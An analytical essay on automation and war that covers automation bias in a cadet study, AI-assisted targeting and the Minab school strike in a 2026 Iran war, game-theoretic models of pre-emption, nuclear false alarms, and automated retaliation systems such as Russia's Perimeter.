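The follow-up by Kahn and colleagues addresses some of this. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 of the 529 cadets they had invited at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

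| Easier rounds with AI advice | Young public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Predicted chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow bad advice. They also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the public barely distinguished between the two. This is encouraging for militaries because it suggests that officers can learn to ask how well tested a system is before relying on it.

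Kahn and colleagues are probably wrong to read the third row of the table as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. The analysis seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed, and a cadet who kept that answer was not rejecting advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis counts 516, which is nearly all of them.

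The comparison between the groups has other weaknesses. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets were mostly men and the public sample was mostly women, though the researchers adjusted for sex. Cadets' practice answers were 77 per cent correct, against 52 per cent for the public. The difference between the groups remained after controlling for practice scores and AI background, but the study can't show that military training caused it.

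Automation bias could be more common in the field than in the experiment. The AI's advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time, and earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate. An operator who has seen a system be right 500 times has good reason to trust it and may miss its next mistake. The experiment also didn't test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Kahn and colleagues note that if a military orders its staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the result can be just as bad even if no individual is biased.

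### AI-supported targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). NATO also uses this decision-support system. The software company Palantir builds Maven, which includes Anthropic's AI model Claude (Defense One, 2026).

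Maven's main effect was on speed. Kahn and colleagues report that before the Iran war, 20 people in an American corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. During the war, it reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

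A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though many people worked in parallel and planners may have studied some sites for years. Reviewing each target for ten minutes would take 167 hours of work, so a commander who wants to keep up the pace has to find those hours or shorten the reviews. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

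Unlike Phalanx, Maven was not used as an automated response in Iran. It proposed targets in a campaign that the two governments had chosen to begin, and there is no public evidence that it fired any weapons itself. Its record there is therefore evidence about whether humans check the targets software proposes, but not about whether software can detect a coming attack.

### The Minab school strike

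On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Estimates of the dead range from about 150 to 175, including at least 120 children. The evidence points to the United States, although President Trump blamed Iran. The research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and ProPublica notes that no other party to the war is known to have Tomahawks. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial US military inquiry also found American forces likely responsible.

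The Trump administration had still not accepted responsibility by mid-October. Bloomberg reported then that officials planned to withhold the Pentagon's findings until after the November elections (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Much of what follows therefore comes from leaks.

The site's history suggests how the mistake could have happened. The school building stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards until a wall was built between them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International satellite analysis cited by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an American analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Investigators found that the military had missed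 the analyst's note and that its computer systems did not share information.

Maven's role in choosing this building is less clear than its role in the campaign. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg's sources in the Pentagon review also named overreliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan (2026) repeats this list, but the article's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, mentions only AI. Semafor's sources blame humans rather than AI in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. David Petraeus, a retired general with no stated role in the inquiry, believes that a human made the final decision.

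These accounts can be reconciled if Maven recommended the site because an old database listed it as military, and a human then approved it. It is harder to tell whether the software made the mistake more likely. Semafor points out that reviewers who had only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Such reviewers might have approved it even without AI. But satellite images showed the new walls and a separate entrance, so a reviewer who compared recent images with old ones could have caught the error. To know whether automation bias played a part, investigators would have to establish whether anyone had time to make that comparison, and whether Maven's recommendation was the reason nobody did.

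According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), a UN fact-finding mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The planners could have aimed at the building deliberately without knowing it was a school, so the finding doesn't establish what they believed or what information Maven gave them.

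US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This could help, since software that connected the analyst's note to the target list might have saved the school. But past use of AI gives little reason to expect it to make strikes safer. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence that early American use of AI targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the military introduced it, although that alone doesn't show that AI caused the increase.

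## How warning and speed can turn defence into a first strike

In the Iran war, software proposed targets after two governments had decided to fight. Warning software matters earlier, when a government that would prefer peace is trying to judge whether its rival is about to attack. The economist Thomas Schelling's RAND paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), examines how two governments that both prefer peace could still end up at war.

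### The burglar downstairs

Schelling imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has one. The burglar would rather leave, and the householder would happily let him. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

Schelling tried to model the intuition that such fears feed on each other until someone fires, but his first attempts failed. In his example, two states, Eastland and Westland, each value peace at 1, a surprise attack on the other at 0.5, a surprise attack on themselves at −0.5 and a simultaneous attack at 0. Each also has a known chance of attacking irrationally or by accident. If Eastland thinks Westland will attack with probability P, attacking is worth 0.5(1 − P) to Eastland and waiting is worth (1 − P) − 0.5P. Waiting is better when P is below 0.5.

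If each state has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, both choose to wait, and the chances stay at 20 per cent. (Schelling assumes that they will settle on restraint when it is best for both.) If Westland's chance is 80 per cent, Eastland attacks to forestall an attack, and Westland, foreseeing this, attacks too. Mutual fear therefore has no effect below the threshold and makes war certain above it, rather than raising the risk gradually.

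A spiral of fear begins when two states, Eastland and Westland, both rely on imperfect warning systems. Each must decide how much evidence of an attack to require before it responds. A state that requires less evidence will miss fewer real attacks but respond to more false alarms. If Eastland becomes more afraid, it lowers its requirement, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Westland then has more reason to be afraid and lowers its own requirement.

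Suppose each state's yearly chance of attacking by mistake is one percentage point plus half of its rival's chance. Both chances end up at 2 per cent. If each state adds nine-tenths of its rival's chance instead of half, both end up at 10 per cent. If each adds all of it, both chances keep rising.

Schelling calls the result a prisoner's dilemma, since both states would be safer with less sensitive systems. In his model, two states do best with no warning system at all if they are equally likely to attack on purpose and must use identical systems. He also shows that a state can gain by visibly weakening its own ability to surprise its rival, because the rival then has less reason to strike in self-defence. But a deal on sensitivity is hard to enforce, because sensitivity depends on how long each side will wait to be sure, which outsiders can't observe. In modern warning software, sensitivity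 may be a single number that an officer could change in seconds.

### A rule for striking first

With peace valued at zero, the threshold from the hypothetical crisis is *a/b*, and a state strikes first if *p* > *a/b*, where *p* is the probability of an enemy attack, *a* is the state's loss if it strikes first, and *b* is its larger loss if it is struck first. In that crisis *a* was 40 and *b* was 100, so the threshold was 40 per cent.

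Schelling's own criterion compares the losses from two mistakes. The loss from attacking a state that was not going to attack is *a*, and the extra loss from failing to attack a state that was going to attack is *b* − *a*. He would strike when the odds of an attack, p/(1 − p), exceed a/(b − a). This is equivalent to p exceeding a/b, the same threshold as before.

The rule assumes that a state loses as much by striking first whether or not the enemy was about to attack. In practice it probably loses more if the enemy wasn't, because the strike starts a war that would not otherwise have happened and alienates allies. If the loss from a mistaken strike is *e*, the threshold becomes e/(e + b − a). With *e* at 60, the threshold rises from 40 to 50 per cent.

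The rule also assumes that waiting causes no loss if no attack comes. In *Striking First: A History of Thankfully Lost Opportunities*, the political scientist Richard Betts (2003) points out that Israel did lose by waiting in 1967, because it had to call up its reserves to match Arab numbers and keeping them away from their jobs for long risked economic collapse. If waiting causes a loss of *w* whether or not the enemy attacks, the threshold falls to (a − w)/b. With *w* at 10, it falls from 40 to 30 per cent.

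Other assumptions are harder to quantify. The rule treats the choice as now or never, takes *p* as fixed even though the rival is watching and may react, and assumes that leaders care only about average losses. It also assumes that they know *p*, which a warning system is supposed to provide.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 10,000. Eastland's sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of quiet nights. Bayes' rule, the formula applied earlier to launcher movements, gives about a 9 per cent chance of attack after one alarm.

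Eastland also has a second sensor, equally accurate, whose errors are independent of the first one's. Counting cases over ten million nights, with attacks on 1,000 of them, is the easiest way to see what the second sensor adds.

| Evidence | Nights with an attack | Nights without one | Chance of attack | If a/b = 0.5 | If a/b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm, second sensor not yet checked | 990 | 9,999 | 9% | Wait | Strike |
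| Alarms from both sensors | 980 | 10 | 99% | Strike | Strike |
| One alarm, second sensor silent | 10 | 9,989 | 0.1% | Wait | Wait |

A state with a ratio of 0.05 expects to lose twenty times as much if its enemy strikes first as it would if it struck first itself. A state might be in this position if it kept all its missiles at two bases that everyone can see. It would strike after one alarm, and about ten times in eleven it would be attacking a country that had not attacked.

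Even this state should usually wait for its second sensor. Let *a* be 5 and *b* be 100. Striking after the first alarm brings a loss of 5. Waiting, and striking only if the second sensor confirms the alarm, brings an average loss of about 0.5, because the second sensor nearly always shows that no strike is needed. If a real attack has a 20 per cent chance of landing before the second sensor reports, the average loss from waiting rises to about 2.2, which is still less than 5. Striking at once is better only if that chance is above about 53 per cent. A few more minutes, whether from a distant radar, a harder bunker or a rival that keeps its missiles further away, can therefore prevent a war.

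The second alarm is this informative only if the sensors fail for different reasons. If they share software and half of the first sensor's false alarms also appear on the second, two alarms mean a 16 per cent chance of attack instead of 99 per cent. If a crisis raises the estimated chance of attack before any alarm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a single alarm implies a 91 per cent chance of attack.

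Schelling warned that better warning systems do not always make war less likely. Suppose engineers cut the false-alarm rate to a tenth, 0.01 per cent, so that an alarm now means a 50 per cent chance of attack. A state with a ratio of 0.3 used to ignore single alarms. It waited for both its sensors to agree, and would have made about ten mistaken strikes over those ten million nights. One alarm is now enough to pass its threshold, and if it strikes without waiting for the second sensor, it will make about 1,000.

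### When no peaceful bargain will hold

Two states in a dispute can usually find a settlement that both prefer to war, because war is costly. The political scientist James Fearon shows in *Rationalist Explanations for War* how a first-strike advantage can prevent such a settlement from lasting. Suppose Eastland and Westland are dividing a province worth 1, and Eastland's share is *x*. Let *f* be Eastland's chance of winning a war if it strikes first and *s* its chance if Westland does. War costs Eastland c₁ and Westland c₂.

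Eastland keeps the peace only if *x* is at least f − c₁, which is what it could expect from attacking. Westland keeps the peace only if its own share, 1 − x, is at least 1 − s − c₂, so *x* can be at most s + c₂. A share that satisfies both exists only if

f − s ≤ c₁ + c₂.

The first-strike advantage must be no greater than the two sides' combined costs of war. If war costs each side 0.08, the advantage can be at most 0.16.

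| | Smaller advantage | Larger advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Eastland's chance of winning if it strikes first | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Eastland's chance of winning if Westland strikes first | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| First-strike advantage | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Combined costs of war | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Least that Eastland will accept | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Most that Westland will concede | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Can a bargain hold? | Yes | No |

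Even with the larger advantage, some divisions of the province would be better for both states than war, because they cannot both strike first. But neither can trust the other to keep to such a division. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back, but who would both rather live in peace than fight openly. Repeated dealings can't build trust between them, since whoever is betrayed may not survive to retaliate.

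Automated software that finds and hits launchers quickly could widen the gap between *f* and *s*, and cheap unmanned forces could lower the costs of war. Both changes would make peace harder to keep. If each side's cost fell to 0.04, even the smaller advantage in the table would be too large for peace to hold. But Fearon notes that people also use "offensive advantage" to mean other things. If technology only makes attacking cheaper than defending, the range of workable bargains shrinks but does not vanish. If it makes total victory and total defeat more likely than stalemate, war becomes riskier, and cautious states may avoid it. A claim that drones or AI "favour the offence" could have any of these meanings.

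Fearon doubts that the extreme case explains real wars. European leaders in 1914 overestimated the value of striking first, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. They began to worry about moving first only late in the July crisis, and the political disadvantages of doing so weighed against it to the end. He finds it more plausible that a first-strike advantage makes other causes of war worse. In the table's first case, any share for Eastland from 0.52 to 0.58 would avoid war. If Eastland overestimates its chance of winning by seven percentage points, it will demand at least 0.59, and war will follow. With no first-strike advantage and a 0.55 chance of winning either way, the range would run from 0.47 to 0.63, and the same mistake would not lead to war.

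Powell (2006) treats first-strike advantages as one of several situations in which a large, rapid shift in power can make bargaining break down. Westland's launchers create such a shift in the hypothetical crisis, because Eastland can destroy them at ten in the evening but not after midnight. Westland may sincerely promise not to use them, but Eastland has to decide whether to strike before it can find out whether Westland will keep that promise.

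### Launch on warning

Warning time matters most with nuclear missiles. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast can arrive in about ten. A state that fears losing its own missiles on the ground can put them in submarines or hardened silos and plan to absorb the first strike. Or it can launch on warning, firing while the enemy's missiles are still in the air.

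On paper this is retaliation. But if the warning is false, the state that thinks it is retaliating has in fact struck first.

Launching does not stop missiles already on their way, so the state gains little from it beyond the use of weapons it would otherwise lose. Suppose the state's loss is 90 if it launches on a false alarm, 95 if it launches during a real attack, and 100 if it rides out a real attack. A government with these values should launch only if it puts the probability of a real attack above 90/(90 + 100 − 95), or about 95 per cent. It might still adopt launch on warning to deter a deliberate attack, because a rival that expects to hit empty silos has less to gain, but the policy can also make an accidental war more likely.

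Automation played a large part in this long before today's AI. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes early-warning systems that rely heavily on automation to alert their operators, and command systems that can retarget missiles rapidly or send up rockets to transmit launch codes to silos. Some of this automation has been uncontroversial, but some has contributed to near-accidents.

### The false alarms of 1983 and 1995

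Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Relations were very bad, and earlier that month the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, decided that the warning was false. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had detected nothing after several minutes. He was right that it was a false alarm, which occurred because the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

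Petrov's reasoning fits the probabilities well. A single fault in the satellite system could have produced all five reports, so they were not independent alarms. The small number of missiles also suggested a false alarm. If 1 per cent of real first strikes would begin with about five missiles, and half of false alarms show about that number, a 9 per cent chance of attack falls to 0.2 per cent. The lack of a radar detection was weaker evidence than it may seem, because the radar could not see over the horizon and would have missed a real missile at first.

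According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), Petrov decided not to report the warning up the chain of command, though other accounts differ on whether he told his superiors. He may have saved the world, as people often say, but he had no authority to launch anything, and nobody knows whether the leaders above him would have believed a report of five missiles.

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a Trident missile fired from an American submarine. Officers feared that it carried a nuclear weapon meant to explode high up and blind their radars before the main attack. Aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. The Russian military tracked the rocket for eight of the ten minutes that its procedures allowed for a decision before establishing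 that the rocket was heading out to sea.

Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch in advance, but the ministry did not pass the message to the military. A phone call from the ministry would have helped. The radar had detected a real rocket and tracked it correctly, so a more sensitive one would have made no difference. Faster tracking software might also have helped, by leaving Yeltsin more than two minutes to decide.

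In both cases people waited for a second source of information. A programmer could write the rule "expect hundreds of missiles" into a warning system, but only after thinking of it. It is less clear what the same people would have done during a war. In 1995 Russia and the United States were not in a crisis, so a surprise attack was hard to believe.

### From launches to preparations

Satellites and radars detect missiles after launch. AI might let a state act on earlier signs of preparation, such as fuel trucks, cancelled leave, unusual radio traffic or launchers leaving their garrisons. A warning could then come days before an attack instead of minutes.

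An early warning can make war less likely. Eastland could use the extra days to call Westland's leaders, ask a third country what it knows or move its own missiles somewhere safer. Moving the missiles is risky, because Westland's software may classify the movement as preparation for an attack.

But early warning also makes striking first more useful. After Westland has launched, Eastland can only save its own missiles, and in the example above it should require 95 per cent certainty. Before Westland has launched, Eastland might prevent the attack altogether. If the harm from a justified strike is scored at 40, from a mistaken one at 60 and from an enemy first strike at 100, the threshold is 50 per cent. As the trigger moves earlier, the evidence gets weaker and a government needs less certainty to act. The response also changes from launch on warning to a pre-emptive strike.

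The Soviet Union tried, without AI, to predict an attack by watching for preparations. By May 1981, according to CIA and KGB accounts, its leaders believed that the United States was planning a secret nuclear attack. They started Operation RYaN, in which agents abroad watched the people who would have to carry out such an attack, so that Moscow could pre-empt it. In the same period, American bombers sometimes tested Soviet radars by flying straight at Soviet airspace and turning away at the last moment, which must have looked alarming. The Soviet Union never struck, so RYaN is evidence that a frightened government can look for signs of attack, find some and still hold back.

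AI could also make a first strike more effective. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it may make nuclear warheads, long-range missiles and submarines much easier to find, and that autonomous weapons could knock out command systems especially quickly. Both would threaten a state's ability to retaliate, which is the main reason not to attack it. *Out of the Loop Again* describes a similar worry about hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones, which leave less time to respond.

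*Out of the Loop Again* also sets out the claim that automation could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Detecting more real attacks would help the state under attack and discourage its rival from attacking. Engineers have some hope of testing the claim for launch detection, because they can observe missile tests and space launches. They have no comparable record for software that predicts attacks, but a government might trust such software anyway if the same company's launch detector had worked well for years.

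### How often fear has led to war

The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 1995 that pre-emptive wars almost never happen, which suggests that mutual fear does not easily turn into war. According to Betts, Reiter found three in the past century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. RAND, applying a stricter standard, considers only the Six-Day War unambiguously pre-emptive.

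Betts's explanation of why pre-emption is rare is similar to the a/b rule. Governments can seldom tell whether a rival's preparations are aggressive or just a nervous reaction to their own. The harm from starting a war is certain, while the enemy's attack is only probable. He thinks pre-emption is right given "two big ifs": if intelligence is fully reliable and if striking first would reduce the damage.

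Reiter's finding is strong evidence that states in a crisis are usually not close to striking. During the Cold War, neither superpower attacked the other despite false alarms, high alerts and leaders who feared the worst. Anyone who expects automation to make pre-emption common has to explain what it would change.

Warning software would probably make leaders feel more certain that a rival was about to attack. If uncertainty about a rival's intentions has held governments back, software that reports a 90 per cent chance of attack could remove that restraint, even if the figure is unreliable. The three cases give little reason to trust governments' judgment of such threats. Betts thinks it almost certain that American forces would not have attacked China in 1950, and historians still argue over whether Egypt would have attacked Israel in 1967. The small number of cases may also partly reflect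 the superpowers' efforts to make their nuclear weapons less vulnerable, and it is impossible to know from the record what would have happened without those efforts.

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, finds a much higher number because he asks a broader question. He studied 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 and counted those in which a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. His best estimate is that 29 per cent (range 19 to 33), or about 23 wars, were pre-emptive or preventive. His data don't show how imminent each threat was, so he can't separate the two types, and his result doesn't contradict Reiter's.

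Together, the two counts suggest that most of Lindley's wars were preventive. The states that started them had on average less than half the power of the states they attacked, which he reads as a sign of desperation. This suggests that automation would more often lead to war through fear of a rival's future forces than through a warning of imminent attack. A weak state that expects its stronger neighbour to have an unbeatable automated army in five years might attack without waiting for a warning.

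### Who decides

Another objection is that political leaders, not machines, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Leaders consider things that no sensor measures, such as allies, elections and their place in history. They have also turned down advice to strike. Betts recalls that a secretary of the navy, a senator and a general were among those promoting an attack on the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, and officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities in the 1960s. Such proposals never got very far, but they were for preventive attacks, which leaders would have had months to consider, so they are weaker evidence of what a president would do with ten minutes to decide.

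The objection works well against the idea of a computer starting a nuclear war alone, leaving aside systems built to retaliate automatically. It is weaker against the concern that warning software can influence a leader's decision. In the a/b rule, the leader chooses *a* and *b*, but *p* comes from the software. A president who would strike at 50 per cent but never at 10 per cent has, in effect, left the decision to whoever chose the starting estimate and the alarm threshold. This matters less if the president has time to ask how the software produced the number, and advisers who can answer.

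The objection also covers only nuclear weapons. Eastland's president might insist on approving any nuclear launch and still let a general bomb Westland's launchers within minutes of an alarm. If some of those launchers carry nuclear missiles, Westland's president may take the raid for the start of a nuclear first strike, and will have to decide quickly whether to use the remaining missiles.

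## How automated retaliation changes threats

Governments threaten nuclear retaliation because the threat might prevent a first attack. But once a country has been attacked, retaliating can't bring back the people it has lost and may provoke a second attack. A rival that recognizes this may doubt that the government would carry out its threat, especially if the threat protects something less than the country's survival.

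### Why a ruinous threat is hard to believe

Suppose Eastland threatens a nuclear strike if Westland seizes the disputed province. For Eastland, losing the province is a loss of 10 and a nuclear war is a loss of 1,000. Once Westland's troops are in the province, carrying out the threat would raise Eastland's loss from 10 to 1,000, so its president would probably do nothing. Westland can work this out in advance and invade.

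Eastland's president could instead switch on a machine that fires if Westland's troops cross the border, and that nobody can switch off. The president could not back out later. Political scientists call this tying one's hands, and often compare it to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

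Leaders can also commit themselves to retaliating by making public promises or by giving junior officers the authority to launch. But Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Delegating Destruction* that a person must still choose to fire and may refuse. They quote the political scientist Dan Reiter: "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal." Schelling imagined an automatic retaliation device as a "little black box". Johnson (2023) explains in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* that the more automatic the box is, the less an enemy gains by testing its owner's resolve.

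The threat doesn't have to be certain to deter Westland. Suppose Westland would gain 10 by taking the province and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If an invasion leads to nuclear war with probability *r*, its expected payoff from invading is 10(1 − r) − 1,000r, which is negative once *r* is above about 1 per cent.

Eastland has to consider what happens if the threat fails. Suppose that without the machine Westland has a 50 per cent chance of invading, which gives Eastland an average loss of 5. A machine that always fires at invaders is an improvement only if its total chance of firing, at a real invasion or by mistake, is below 0.5 per cent. A machine that fires in only 2 per cent of invasions would still deter Westland, if Westland calculates correctly. If that machine never fires by mistake, Eastland is better off with it as long as the chance that Westland invades anyway is below about 17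 per cent. Schelling described this kind of threat as one that "leaves something to chance".

### How Perimeter works

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, to retaliate even if an attack killed the country's leaders. It worked roughly as follows, according to Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, and Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*:

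1. Early-warning sensors report a missile attack, and the leadership sends a preliminary command. This launches nothing, but it allows command posts to transmit a launch order later.
2. The command posts wait for that order from the central command post.
3. Officers in a deep bunker check whether nuclear weapons have exploded on Soviet territory and whether they have lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff.
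4. If both have happened, the officers gain the authority to order a launch themselves. They can still decide not to.
5. If they give the order, command missiles take off carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads, and broadcast it as they fly over the country.
6. Surviving missiles in silos then launch without any action by their crews. Later versions of the system can also reach mobile missiles, submarines and bombers.

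The Soviet military tested the launch chain on 13 November 1984. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes how a simulated war room in Leningrad activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an intercontinental missile there, which launched automatically towards Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first took them for an unremarkable test.

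Blair's article, the first public account of the system, described it as almost entirely automatic, with a small team carrying out "certain mechanical procedures". His source, Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had worked on Soviet nuclear command, later clarified that people in the bunker made the final decision. The journalist David Hoffman agrees, writing in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race* that Soviet planners had second thoughts about full automation and left the choice to three duty officers.

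Other accounts differ. *The Dead Hand* (2009) cites declassified interviews with former Soviet officials that raise the possibility of a fully automatic system, though some of the officials doubted that the Soviet Union ever fully deployed Perimeter. The best documentary evidence supports Yarynich. Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's defence industry department, complained in a memo that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had not received enough attention. He would have had no reason to complain if the system had already been fully automatic. Even under the proposal, leaders would have switched on the automatic mode only when war seemed close, and would have told the enemy.

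Perimeter returned to the news in September 2026, when journalists reported that Russia had expanded a command bunker inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) includes Podvig's objection that Russia had never deactivated it. Viktor Khalin, a retired general who helped develop the system, has written that it can now retaliate in "automated" and "automatic" modes. In the automatic mode, no officer has to make a further decision once leaders have switched it on.

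Podvig thinks this matters less than it seems to. The automatic option already existed in the 1980s, and an officer who turns a key whenever a red light comes on does little more than an automatic switch would. He worries more about the first step, when people or software assess the warning and leaders send the preliminary command. Russia has automated much of that assessment. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, reports that designers removed a channel that let operators judge satellite data by eye, because they trusted the experts who wrote the algorithm more than a less qualified and possibly frightened operator. The software raises the threat level by itself, and the operator can only argue that it has made a mistake.

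But officers don't always obey the light. In the 1970s the Soviet rocket forces' central command post sent a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error. An officer in the bunker would have less reason to doubt the light, since by then nuclear weapons would have exploded and the bunker would have lost contact with Moscow.

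### How assured retaliation can prevent a first strike

If a country believes that killing its enemy's leaders would prevent retaliation, it has a reason to attack them first. A retaliation system like the Soviet Union's Perimeter removes that reason if the country knows about it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which Yarynich called "utter stupidity", according to a column in West Hawaii Today (2012), because a hidden system can't deter anyone.

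A hidden system can still restrain its owner. A Wired article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* reports that Perimeter's designers meant it to stop Soviet leaders from launching too early in a crisis. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow in any case can wait to find out whether an alarm is real.

The launch-on-warning example shows how large this effect could be. In that example, the state assigned a loss of 100 to waiting through a real attack, and should launch only if it was about 95 per cent sure the attack was real. Suppose that without Perimeter it couldn't retaliate after waiting, and that this raises the loss to 130 because the enemy would survive to dictate terms. The same formula then gives a threshold of 90/(90 + 130 − 95), or 72 per cent. Perimeter raises the threshold back to about 95 per cent, so a false alarm that leaves the state 80 per cent sure of an attack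 would no longer start a war.

This assumes that enough missiles survive, because Perimeter protects the order to launch but not the missiles that receive it. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates an interview in which Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's rocket forces, said that by the time the system was working "we will already have few means remaining". He also argued that Russia would have to adopt a doctrine of pre-emptive strikes if the United States put missiles in Europe. He therefore didn't think Perimeter made it safe to wait for an attack, even though he knew the system worked.

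The United States dealt with the same problem by delegating authority to people. Blair writes that commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These arrangements lasted from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. They offer similar assurance of retaliation, and an officer can still notice that something is wrong, but they give more people the power to start a nuclear war.

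### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that new weapons leave American presidents too little time to respond. By their figures, a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive without warning.

They consider three traditional remedies. The United States could build forces that can survive a surprise attack, for instance by putting missiles on trucks and trains. It could collect better intelligence on enemy preparations and adopt a "kill or be killed" policy of pre-emptive nuclear attack. Or it could place missiles close to Russia and China, so that those countries also had little time to respond, in the hope of forcing them to negotiate.

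Lowther and McGiffin's fourth option is an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance for different attacks, and order the launch. They are less committed to this option than their title suggests. They acknowledge that an AI can practise the board game Go millions of times but can't practise nuclear war, and they say that which option the United States chooses is not their main concern.

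Lowther and McGiffin's proposed American AI system would lack the best safeguard of Perimeter, the Soviet system. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions, and sensors are much less likely to report a false explosion than a false missile launch. The American system would automate launch on warning by acting while the missiles were still in the air. In 1983, Soviet satellites reported sunlight as five missiles. An American AI that received a similar report might have fired before ground radar could show that it was false. The case for Perimeter is that it makes retaliation more certain and makes it safe to wait for better evidence, but Lowther and McGiffin's system would only make retaliation more certain.

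In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replies that the threat is not so new. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary missile but slower over long distances, so leaders would have more time. Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports, but it can't reach Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, headquarters of the command in charge of American nuclear forces. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a serious problem, but the Soviet Union could have used them too.

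Even if the threat had grown, O'Brien doubts that software could correctly assess what was happening. A Go program always has complete information about the board, but in a crisis an enemy would feed false information to American sensors, and in a war it would destroy some of them. AI has become much better at handling ambiguous information since O'Brien wrote, but a clever enemy would tailor its deceptions to the software. O'Brien would use AI to help analysts, and recalls that in 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a nuclear storage site and unloading in Cuba, but didn't connect them until after the missile crisis.

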